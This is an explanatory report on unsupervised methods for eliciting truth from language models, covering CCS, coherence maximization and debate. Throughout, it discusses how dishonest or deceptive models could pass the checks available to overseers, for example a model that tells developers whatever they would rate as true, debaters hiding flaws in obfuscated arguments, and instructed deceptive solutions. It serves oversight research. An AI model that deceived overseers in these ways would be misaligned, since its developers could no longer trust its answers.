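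CCS's accuracy appears to come mostly from the confidence term. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes with one term at a time on five datasets where CCS does well. Probes trained with only the confidence term averaged between 81% and 100% accuracy, depending on the dataset, compared with 60% to 70% for those trained with only the consistency term. The confidence term pulled probes toward the directions in which the activations vary most.

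Burns and colleagues' own results had suggested the same thing. They tried using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, to find the direction along which the paired activations differ most, without a consistency term. This method was 70.1% accurate, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues later found that the two methods gave the same answers more often than their accuracies would predict.

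This also explains why CCS often succeeds. People construct each pair of texts to differ in little except their truth, so truth is often the most salient difference left after normalization. The direction CCS finds can also be fairly general. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon product reviews and tested it on other tasks, it averaged 71.8% accuracy.

Burns and colleagues found that misleading prompts lowered UnifiedQA's own accuracy but not that of CCS. This result is weaker support than it first appears, because they also noted that putting correctly answered questions first had a similar effect. The misleading prompts may therefore have lowered the model's accuracy only because they were unusual.

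### Four experiments with distractions

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds when something other than truth is salient. They used Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and two versions of a smaller model, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, the second of which had extra training in following instructions. For each setting they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights (seeds). They reported all 50, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the one with the lowest loss out of ten. They also tried PCA and k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters.

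Farquhar and colleagues used prompts that asked whether film reviews from the IMDb dataset were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. A substantial number of the CCS probes separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with 100% accuracy, and PCA and k-means also mostly separated the prompts by the added word.

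A commenter on the post asked how this was possible, since both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that detects "Banana" would output 1 for both texts, which gives the worst possible consistency term. The reply was that the probe detects a combination of the word and the answer:

| End of the text | Probe output |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 |
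| negative. Shed | 1 |

Each pair now has one 1 and one 0, so the loss is zero, and the probe labels every banana review positive and every shed review negative. Normalization removes the difference between "positive" and "negative", but it doesn't remove the combination of that label with "banana" or "shed", which language models seem to represent separately.

The effect varied by model and dataset. It was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, although some CCS probes on that model still found the words. In Chinchilla, the correct answer remained more prominent than the random word on DBpedia, a dataset about the topics of short texts, and PCA and k-means did well there.

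**A stated opinion.** Real data is unlikely to contain random words like these, so the second experiment added a fictional expert's opinion to each review, again positive or negative at random. With Chinchilla, the probes predicted the expert's opinion regardless of the review. One mention of the opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several in T5-FLAN-XXL.

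In the third experiment, the prompt implied the character's opinion on the text without stating it. It showed the character choosing the correct topic for some texts but always answering wrongly about companies, out of opposition to capitalism. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave the character's wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics. Reversing such a probe's answers would correct it on companies but make it wrong about everything else. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate in this experiment, and all the methods did well with T5-FLAN-XXL.

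**Changes of prompt.** The last experiment added no distraction. It compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt was plain, and the other two called for literal, carefully researched answers, with one presenting them as a professor's. With Chinchilla, both did better than the plain prompt, most clearly for PCA and k-means, though the other models showed less of a pattern. Burns and colleagues had found that accuracy still varied between prompts with CCS, but only about half as much as with the models' own answers. Without an answer key, nobody could tell which prompt gave the most accurate results.

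The experiments with opinions are the most worrying, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues think very many features of a model could satisfy the conditions, not just a few as Burns and colleagues had argued, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

Their evidence for this is incomplete. They acknowledge that the probe in the second experiment may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than what the expert believed. They also tried to show that CCS can pick up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but the probes they got were inconsistent and inaccurate. Most of them still thought the underlying hypothesis was about 90% to 95% likely to be true, and they thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly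 help make AI systems safe.

### Later tests of CCS probes

All three models date from 2022 or earlier, and the later tests also used models far weaker than today's best. These scores are mainly of historical interest, but the theorems apply to any model.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on newer models and found a partial remedy. They average the two activations in each pair, group pairs with similar averages, and normalize each group separately. Within the group of banana reviews, the combination of word and answer is the same for every "positive" text, so subtracting the group's average removes it. The truth survives because each group contains both positive and negative reviews. These were the accuracies for Mistral-7B:

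| Method | Random words | Stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with separate normalization | 77% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with separate normalization | 81% | 69% |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 94% | 85% |

The failures also looked somewhat different. The stated opinion brought most of Mistral's CCS probes down to about chance, but only a few had learned the opinion. It often interfered with CCS on the other models too, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result for the implied opinion on any of the three models they tried. Prompts still mattered, since CCS scored 66% on a set of common claims with a plain prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. Separate normalization made almost no difference.

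Canavan and colleagues tested a harder case. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to math problems and added that a professor favored the answer in one of them, chosen at random. Most elicitation methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, and this time separate normalization did not appreciably help CCS or PCA. This may be because the professor's answer was a different number each time, so the prompts didn't fall into clear groups. Less salient changes did less harm. Most methods lost under 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and under 2 when one was in a different tense.

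They also tested statements by politicians, which had labels for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the labels CCS assigned matched political leaning better than accuracy.

CCS can also go wrong when most of the answers in the training data are the same. If every "Yes" text is true, the difference between "Yes" and "No" is also the difference between true and false, and normalization should remove both. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS did much worse when they trained it only on correct solutions. But the same reasoning doesn't explain why it did about as well as usual, or better, when they trained it only on incorrect ones.

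Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, checked whether CCS labels stay consistent when the statement itself is negated. They tested 16 models on pairs of harmful and harmless statements, some of which differed only by the word "not". Replacing "not" with a meaningless string lowered the scores of models that had separated the pairs well, which suggests that their probes had responded to the negation and not just to an extra word. But a probe that accepts every harmless statement and rejects every harmful one gets the same score on each of the paper's two consistency measures as a probe that does the opposite.

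Schouten and Bloem found a salient feature that nobody had deliberately added. They trained CCS on Llama-2-7b with 30 seeds per dataset. Accuracy was 99% or more on simple comparisons and on facts about cities, but it averaged only 59% on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. In COPA the model has to choose, for instance, whether a host serving dinner led to hungry guests or to gracious ones. The strongest contrast in the model's activations was between pleasant and unpleasant options. The second strongest predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

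They discovered this by rewriting CCS to return a ranked list of directions, each scored by how strongly the two texts in a pair oppose each other along it. On datasets where one direction clearly stood out, CCS gave nearly the same accuracy from every random start. Where several had similar scores, its accuracy was less reliable. Computing the scores requires no labels, so users can treat several similar scores as a warning that a dataset contains competing features. Even when one feature dominates, the scores can't show that it is truth rather than, say, the difference between "banana" and "shed".

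## Does it help to require that labels predict one another?

Unlike CCS, internal coherence maximization (ICM) connects the answers to different questions. It searches for labels that a model can predict from one another, so the label on a claim about cats depends partly on the labels on claims about grass and arithmetic. Wen and colleagues presented this as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' criticism of CCS.

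### How ICM scores a labeling

ICM works with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Each item is a claim followed by the words "I think this Claim is", and its label is "True" or "False". To test one label, ICM puts all the other claims and their current labels in the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to the label in question. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the mutual predictability:

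P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled claims)

Here D is the set of labeled claims, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The sum is zero if the model gives every label a probability of 1, and negative otherwise.

A labeling that marks every claim true is very easy to predict, so ICM also counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

The function c is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't. It follows simple rules written by people. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, nor can two different answers to the same math problem.

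The overall score is U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D), where α is a weight that Wen and colleagues initially set to 50. At that weight, a contradictory pair lowers the score by only 2, since the double sum counts it twice. That is about as much as the score falls when one label's probability drops from 100% to 96%. Perhaps for this reason, Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so their search repairs them separately.

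### An example with four claims

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with these claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Hacking unit tests means making a program pass its automatic checks without doing its job.) Claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, as do claims 3 and 4, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labelings. One is the true labeling (false, true, false, true), and another is its exact reverse. Both have a contradiction count of zero, so only the model's own predictions can separate them.

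Wen and colleagues give no numbers for this example. The probabilities below are assumed, with α = 50 and natural logarithms:

| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Assumed probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true (correct) | 95% | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, false, true, false (reversed) | 80% | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, true, true, false (half reversed) | 30% | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
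| True, true, true, true | 96% | −0.16 | 4 | −12.2 |

With these numbers, the correct labeling scores best. The reversed labels are fairly predictable, because any three of them reveal the pattern, but the pattern goes against what the model has learned about harm. The half-reversed labels follow no clear pattern. Marking everything true gives the most predictable labels, and without the penalty for contradictions it would score best, at −8.2.

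If the model instead gave 80% to each correct label and 95% to each reversed one, the two scores would swap and ICM would return the reversed labeling. This can happen with any set of comparisons, because reversing all the labels never creates a contradiction. The rule for math problems is slightly stricter because it forbids marking two different answers to the same problem as true. This rules out reversing all the labels when a problem has two different wrong answers. But the rule still allows a labeling that picks one wrong answer to every problem and marks it true.

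ICM does improve on CCS in one respect. Nobody has to specify which of two groups is the true one, because ICM's labels are the words "True" and "False", which the model has already learned to use.

### The search

A thousand claims have far too many labelings to score them all. ICM therefore borrows from simulated annealing, an optimization technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on so that it doesn't get stuck:

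1. Choose eight claims at random, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another claim, which may already have a label. Unlabeled claims with a logical connection to labeled ones get about a hundred times the usual weight.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the other labels.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent pair of labels for those two claims and take the pair with the highest score. Do the same for other contradictions.
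5. Keep the result if the score has risen. If it has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep the result with probability e^(Δ/T), and otherwise go back to the previous labels.
6. Return to step 2.

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls to 10/(1 + 0.99 log n) at step n. The search therefore accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step, 6% at the hundredth and 2% at the thousandth.

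The order of steps 4 and 5 matters when the existing labels are wrong but agree with one another. A correct new label would contradict them, and a search that compared scores immediately would probably reject it. ICM first tries changing the old labels.

Wen and colleagues chose eight starting labels as a compromise between labeling no claims and labeling all of them. With no starting labels, the model had too little context to understand the task and performed close to chance. When they labeled every claim at the start, either at random or with the model's own first guesses, the search often got stuck in a poor solution.

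### How accurate are the labels?

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model learns as much from ICM's labels as from correct ones. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for GSM8K, where the task is to judge solutions to grade-school math problems, and the 70-billion-parameter version for the rest. In Alpaca, the model has to decide which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. The second version of their paper reports these accuracies on new examples:

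| Task | Correct labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not reported |

Alpaca has no answer key, so the test treated the majority view of four people as correct, while each human training label came from one person. ICM thus came closer to the majority view than training on individual opinions did. On the author-gender task, the human training labels were only 53.8% accurate, barely better than guessing, so they provided little useful supervision.

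Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a leading model in 2025. They used a faster variant that replaces long prompts with fine-tuning (further training on examples). The variant divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part and uses that model to relabel the remaining part. They labeled 5,000 pairs of replies this way, trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train the assistant. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on high-quality human labels.

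A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus then graded both assistants. They scored about the same on average, with the ICM assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on math and coding. The first version of the work, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its ICM assistant beat the human-supervised one. ICM's advantage over good human labels disappeared with the stronger model. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were especially good for math and coding.

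### Does the search fall into false solutions?

Wen and colleagues looked for false solutions in three ways, with mixed results. First, they made all eight starting labels wrong. On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search corrected early mistakes. This is reassuring, but eight wrong labels are much easier to overcome than a complete and coherent false labeling.

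Next, they removed the logical rule. Performance on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on Alpaca the search nearly always ended with the same label on every claim. Mutual predictability alone thus led to a useless answer on Alpaca, which a one-line rule written by people had prevented. That rule excludes identical labels, but the four-claim example showed that it does not exclude reversed ones.

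The last test used a preference that the model had no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and treated that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, even though preferring the poem that mentions the sun is a coherent rule. So, like CCS, ICM tends to find a coherent labeling based on something already salient to the model, rather than just any coherent labeling.

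### Simpler methods do about as well

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a 2026 post by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, tests which parts of ICM matter. They first tried prompts containing a few randomly labeled examples, which show the model what the task looks like but give no information about the right answers. Depending on the dataset, this closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the model's unaided accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labeled examples.

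They then tried bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims, those labels become examples in the next prompt, and the process repeats. Combined with a rule against contradictions, this closed 83% to 100% of the gap, and with fine-tuning it closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. This method never computes mutual predictability, which suggests that ICM's elaborate search is unnecessary on these tasks. But it may raise mutual predictability indirectly, because each new label depends on earlier ones, so the results don't show that mutual predictability is useless.

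Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM itself with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the author-gender task, it reached about 65% and then fell to 60%, and without an answer key nobody could have known to stop either search at its peak.

They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA result. Its consistency rule used the correct answers, because it required any two replies with the same correct label to receive the same label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. If the model is sure that one of them is wrong, the rule forces it to mark the others wrong too. ICM's 90.9% therefore overstates what it can do without supervision, though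 probably not by much, since removing the rule had only a moderate effect.

ICM's large advantage over CCS also needs qualification, because CCS reads the activations of an unchanged model, whereas ICM's labels are used to teach the model the task. When Shrivastava and colleagues compared CCS with a probe inspired by mutual predictability, the two did about equally well. Both methods favor a probe that separates its two groups by a wide margin.

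The simpler methods still don't solve the problem. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, training on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. The datasets were also easy in that no false but widely held belief competed with the truth.

### Whose answers does ICM find?

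Moral questions offer an indirect test of that problem, because people have several well-developed sets of answers to them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran ICM with four models on Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced verdicts on everyday conduct. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model.

They also used ETHICS, a benchmark that groups scenarios by moral theory. With the smaller Llama model, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, where the model judges which of two experiences is more pleasant.

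A label counts as accurate here if it matches the annotators' verdict. The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the benchmark's creators discarded scenarios on which the annotators disagreed too much. High accuracy shows that ICM can recover a common moral outlook, but it doesn't show that other outlooks would be less coherent.

Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced social bias, but this result is harder to interpret. They used 8,094 statements that a particular group has, or should have, a particular human right. ICM's error rate was 4.1%, compared with 12.0% for the pretrained models and 9.9% for the chat models. However, the test measures how consistently a model affirms these rights, so marking every statement true would get a perfect score. ICM produced that kind of uniform labeling when it failed on Alpaca.

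Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, made the choice of outlook explicit by naming a group in each claim, as in "The majority of Republicans would answer this question as", followed by an answer. On American survey questions, ICM's labels were 90% accurate for Republicans, 89% for Democrats and 76% for independents. Both parties' labels can be right as descriptions of what each party believes, but without the party's name they would contradict each other wherever the parties disagree, and ICM can recover either set. When the prompt names no group, the score does not guarantee that the model will treat "True" as meaning true rather than what some group believes.

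Coherent labels also influence later answers more than their accuracy would suggest. Mahbub and colleagues put the labels in prompts as examples and had a model predict each group's opinions on further questions. On the American surveys, the model was 81.9% accurate with ICM's labels and 81.0% accurate with the real survey answers. On a set of international surveys, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%.

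They then changed some of ICM's labels at random, keeping overall accuracy the same but lowering coherence. They report a loss of roughly eight points on both sets of surveys, but their detailed scores show a loss of just under five on the international set. Wen and colleagues had seen the same effect on their own tasks.

### Can a false view be more coherent than the truth?

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives an example of how a minority view can win. Suppose that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% put mustard or some other sauce on burgers and ketchup or some other sauce on fries, split evenly among the four combinations at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise is then the least common choice for each food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative, but mayonnaise on both is the most common pair.

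The paper scores a set of answers by its joint likelihood, the probability of the whole set. ICM's score measures only how well each answer can be predicted from the others. In the example, either mayonnaise answer makes the other certain, so the pair gets zero, the best possible mutual predictability. It would still get zero if only 1% of people ate that way.

The paper argues that the two scores nearly agree when there are many questions and each further answer adds little information. But in that case, the rarity of a set of beliefs has little effect on either score. Answers that follow a simple doctrine can also be easier to predict than true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 questions and only 1% of people hold a certain dogma. Once the model recognizes the dogma, it predicts each of the dogma's answers with 99% confidence, and it predicts each true answer with 95%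 confidence. The dogma's joint log-likelihood is about −15, including the penalty for its rarity, and the truth's is about −51, so the dogma scores higher.

The paper replies that a pretrained model has absorbed so many facts that most falsehoods that cohere with one another will still fit badly with what it has learned. The theory requires the true set of answers to be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model, and the paper acknowledges that the search may settle on a false set if this condition fails. But the condition is much weaker than requiring the true set to be more coherent than every other set, and the paper leaves open whether the model's knowledge is enough to single out one best set.

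In one of its experiments, a related search repeatedly rewrote Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to twelve science questions and four emotional ones, each time in light of the other answers. The science answers gradually took on the emotional style, until one described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The paper calls this setup lightly cherry-picked, and the experiment measured style rather than accuracy.

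Mahbub and colleagues found a clearer case in the international surveys. ICM did worst on Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each of these countries, the researchers replaced four of the labels ICM was least sure of with the real survey answers, then ran the search again with those four labels held constant. Accuracy on further questions improved for all three countries, and for Nigeria it rose from about 50% to 70%. When they used the real answers to four randomly chosen questions instead, accuracy for Nigeria was only 42%. The coherence score fell in all three countries as accuracy rose, so ICM's original labels were more coherent than the new ones but less accurate.

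## What do the two failures share, and where do they differ?

ICM's survey labels for Nigeria and the dishonest arguments about icebergs were both wrong, and in each case the method itself gave no sign of it. The iceberg arguments contained a mistake that would have taken too much work to find. A longer search would not have helped ICM, because its labels scored better than the more accurate ones.

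*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* covers debate and ICM in one theory, but its version of debate is too simple to show this difference. Two copies of a model take turns rewriting their arguments for and against a proposition, each responding to the other's latest version. The paper shows that this process tends toward pairs of arguments that the model finds likely together. This version has no judge and does not split arguments into subclaims, so it cannot include a flaw that takes too much work to find. The frame below can. The frame, the calculations, the two small cases and the table that follow are original reasoning, not published results, except where they draw on a named work.

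### One frame for both

Both methods involve a set of claims, the rules that link them, and a subset of the claims that a judge could check directly. A labeling of the claims as true or false *fits* if it breaks no rule and gets every checkable claim right. It *passes* if the checks that people have the resources to run reveal no problem. The true labeling always fits, and any labeling that fits also passes.

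- An obfuscated argument passes but doesn't fit. In the clearest cases only the truth fits, but nobody can afford the check that would show this.
- A coherent false labeling fits, and therefore passes however much anyone checks.

Someone who sees only the results of the feasible checks can't tell these cases apart. Since consistency-based elicitation has no judge, none of its claims count as checkable.

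### The logic tree as a labeling

In Barnes and Christiano's formal-logic example, Alice argues for a false claim, F. Her argument has four leaf claims two levels down, built from the propositions A, B and C. Exactly one leaf is false, but Alice marks all four leaves and F as true.

This labeling breaks no rule of logic. If A, B, C and F were all true, every claim in the tree would be true too. Logic allows all sixteen combinations of the four propositions:

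| A | F | Combinations (B and C can each be true or false) | False leaf claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 4 | None |
| False | True | 4 | One |
| True | False | 4 | One |
| False | False | 4 | One |

Alice's argument is sound only in the first row. Nothing inside the tree rules that row out, so the dishonest tree is itself logically a coherent false labeling, and only evidence from outside the tree can expose it. Evidence against F eliminates the first two rows and leaves eight combinations, two for each of the four possible false leaves. Bob is in this position because he knows that the argument fails but not where.

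A judge who happens to check the false leaf also defeats the argument, but that check is outside evidence too, because it depends on the facts about A, B and C. If the false leaf is one of the two that support A, the judge learns that A is false, but F could still be true.

The same tree can therefore illustrate either failure. If the judge can look up the leaf claims, as debate assumes, Alice's labeling doesn't fit, though in a deep tree it will still usually pass random checks. If nobody can look them up, the labeling fits.

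In the RSA-2048 tree, by contrast, arithmetic determines whether one number divides another, so the answer could not have been different. When Alice marks every range of possible factors as empty, she contradicts arithmetic, even though finding out where would take more computation than anyone has.

Even here, the verdict depends on the rules used. A program would find nothing wrong with Alice's labels if its only rules were that the ranges cover every possible factor and that a number with no smaller prime factors is prime. ICM's consistency rules are about as simple as these.

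### Is a plausible set of answers true?

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* argues that a liar can easily make one answer plausible, but making many related answers plausible together is "equivalent to actually being truthful." A false mathematical argument has to omit the true statements that would expose it, so it should fit badly with other work on the same topic.

The paper supports this with a small experiment. GPT-5 wrote solutions to applied mathematics problems in groups of about five, once honestly and once under instructions to be wrong but convincing. A far weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then scored the solutions. It assigned the deceptive solutions a higher probability than the honest ones when it scored each alone. But the deceptive solutions supported one another less, in that reading some of them raised the probability of the rest by a smaller amount.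 The paper calls its experiments preliminary and says it is unclear whether the signal would detect uninstructed deception.

At depth 10, the logic tree has 1,024 leaf claims. Suppose first that a model reasons perfectly and knows F is false, but has no other information about the propositions in the tree. Then exactly one leaf is false, and each leaf is equally likely to be the false one. The probability that the first k leaves are all true is 1 − k/1,024, which is still 50% after 512 leaves and reaches zero only at the last one. Joint plausibility exposes the lie in this case, but only to someone who goes through most of the tree.

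Suppose the model has no information about whether F is true. All the leaves are true if A and F are both true, which has a probability of 25%. Every other possible labeling has one particular leaf false, and none of these has a probability above 0.1%. Alice's labeling, which marks every leaf true, is therefore at least 256 times as probable as any other, although it is 75% likely to be wrong. A search for the most plausible set of labels would return the obfuscated argument even without Alice's help.

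### Each failure without the other

**A hidden flaw with only one possible answer.** Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. Its square root is just under 90, so it is enough to show that none of the 24 primes below 90 divides it. Her argument has 24 leaf claims, "2 does not divide 8,051", "3 does not divide 8,051" and so on. All are true except the claim about 83, because 83 × 97 = 8,051.

Both debaters know that Alice is wrong. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2^8,050 by it would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The actual remainder is 2,274, which proves that 8,051 isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose that nobody can do more than three divisions, and that the judge can't follow Fermat's theorem. Three random checks then catch the false claim only one time in eight. But only one way of labeling the 24 claims true or false fits, because arithmetic settles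 each of them.

Anyone could do all the divisions for a number this small, but nobody can for RSA-2048, where the remainder test still takes only about two thousand squarings. The assumption that the judge can't follow the theorem is less realistic.

In a more practical example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one model writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The first may write code that fails in a way neither model can easily identify. What the code does on a given input is a matter of fact, so the only difficulty is finding the failure.

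**Two possible answers with no hidden flaw.** Suppose that either Ann or Ben took a key, and that they did not do it together. Ann says that Ben took it, and Ben says that Ann did. There are four claims:

1. Ann took the key.
2. Ben took the key.
3. Ann is telling the truth.
4. Ben is telling the truth.

Only two of the sixteen labelings fit: "true, false, false, true" and "false, true, true, false". One of them is wrong about all four claims. Anyone can read the whole case in a few seconds, and it contains no faulty reasoning. Two debaters could argue about it indefinitely without either making a mistake for the other to find.

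Canavan and colleagues tested something similar with comments from a news site. Each comment could be labeled by whether it was toxic or by another property, such as whether it was sexually explicit, and the prompt specified which to use. Most methods did well when the prompt specified toxicity, the more salient property, and badly when it specified the other. A person could have read any of the comments and seen the difference, but the methods had no way to use that ability.

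### Comparing them point by point

The logic tree has its own column because it falls between the two cases. Here, its leaf claims can be checked, as in a debate.

| | Factoring argument | Logic tree | Two accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the false labeling break a rule? | Yes, at one claim | No | No |
| Does anyone know the conclusion is false? | Both debaters | Both debaters | Only Ann and Ben |
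| Is there a flawed step? | Yes, one | Yes, one, but logic can't reveal it | No |
| Does it take an adversary? | Usually | Usually | No |
| What would unlimited computation change? | It would find the flaw | Nothing, unless someone can also look up the facts | Nothing |
| What would another rule change, if it follows from the existing ones? | It might make the contradiction cheap to detect | Nothing | Nothing |
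| What would a rule with new information change? | Nothing essential, since only one answer fits already | It might rule out F | It might settle the case |
| What would one trusted label on the conclusion change? | It would settle the case | It would settle the case | It would settle the case |
| What would one trusted label on another random claim change? | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | It would settle the case |

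An adversary makes hidden flaws more common, but they can arise without one. A commenter asked Barnes and Christiano what obfuscation would mean for iterated amplification, a proposed method with no opponent, in which a model answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. They replied that the equivalent is a breakdown containing questions the model doesn't know how to answer. A bad breakdown that leads to a wrong answer can look just like a good one unless someone unpacks the entire tree of questions. A dishonest debater can produce such cases on purpose, for whichever conclusion benefits it.

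Obfuscation works because finding the flaw in an argument takes too much computation, so debaters with unlimited computation could refute a false claim about arithmetic. More computation would not correct a coherent false labeling, because a faster search only finds the same highest-scoring labels sooner.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* suggests an exception, arguing that models that reason at greater length will get better at spotting hard-to-find incoherence. This is plausible, but it helps only when the false labeling contains a contradiction. Such a labeling passes the coherence check even though it is incoherent, so, like an obfuscated argument, it has a flaw that is hard to find.

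The two failures differ most clearly in what an additional rule can do. Fermat's theorem follows from the rest of arithmetic, so it doesn't exclude any labeling that arithmetic already allowed. It is still very useful because it replaces a search for factors with a single calculation. In the Ann and Ben example, a rule that follows from the others doesn't help. Only new information would help, such as a rule that whoever took the key must have been in the building, together with the fact that Ben was abroad.

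It is hard to find rules that contain the right information for language models. Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency conditions to rule out trivial distractions like "banana" and "shed", but not the beliefs of people a model can simulate. A new condition excludes those beliefs only if they violate it and the truth doesn't.

**Trusted labels.** In the case of Ann and Ben, one trusted label is enough to decide between the two labelings because they disagree about every claim. A label usually settles less. In the earlier example with three metals, six orders fit, and learning that gold is denser than lead still leaves three. Ten unrelated thefts like this one would require ten labels. Under the CCS loss alone, every labeling has the same loss, so a label on one question gives no information about any other.

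A label also has to be for a claim on which the remaining labelings disagree, and such a label may be impossible to get. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about weather reports. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the developers can check answers about those, but not about whether the sun was shining, which the model may be able to infer. One possible model gives its honest best guess about everything, while another gives whatever answer the developers would rate as true. If the developers correctly rate every answer they can check, both models get perfect marks in training, and they may differ only in their answers about sunshine.

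Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a model's behavior can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. Training might still produce an honest model, but the theorem means that one trusted label on a claim where the honest and dishonest models disagree can be more useful than a thousand on claims where they agree.

### The objection from worldviews

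The first commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post raised the problem of coherent falsehoods, although the post was about hidden flaws. They doubted that the analysis applied to most bad arguments, because the most heated disputes are between worldviews, which "are constructed to be nearly self-consistent." Wrong beliefs come in sets, and whenever one causes a contradiction, others explain it away.

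The commenter's main example was the atheist objection that a God able to create life would have to be even more complex than life. According to the commenter, the Christian answer draws on a philosophy derived from Plato, in which simple things are more powerful than complex ones and God is perfectly simple. The objection has no force within that system. Another reader replied that the other side might well say the same about the commenter, since all arguments rest on unproven assumptions. In this report's terms, each side has a labeling that fits its own rules, and neither can refute the other by looking for faulty steps.

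The objection is right that debate can fail without obfuscation. If Alice and the judge share a false assumption, Alice can win with a short, clear argument based on it. Bob may know exactly which claim is wrong and still lose, because the judge will rule against him when the debate reaches that claim.

It doesn't undermine Barnes and Christiano's finding, though, because their debaters agreed about which answer to the physics problem was right, and one was only pretending to disagree. The commenter also argued that people with opposing ideologies will never agree on each step of a proof. Debate doesn't require them to, because debaters only have to convince the judge.

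The word "nearly" also matters because actual worldviews seem to contain plenty of contradictions. For example, many people answer survey questions about politics differently when the wording changes. If the contradictions are easy to find, an opponent can point them out and debate should work. But a worldview with only a few contradictions that are very hard to find is effectively an obfuscated argument, even though nobody designed it.

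By contrast, a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that most lies would soon contradict themselves. Both comments could be right. A debater who makes up a lie for one debate has had no time to develop answers to objections, whereas the followers of a religion or an ideology may have had centuries. However, a model trained on much of the internet has encountered many of these belief systems, along with their standard replies to objections. A dishonest debater could therefore borrow a coherent set of false claims instead of inventing one, and an elicitation method could find the same set by accident.

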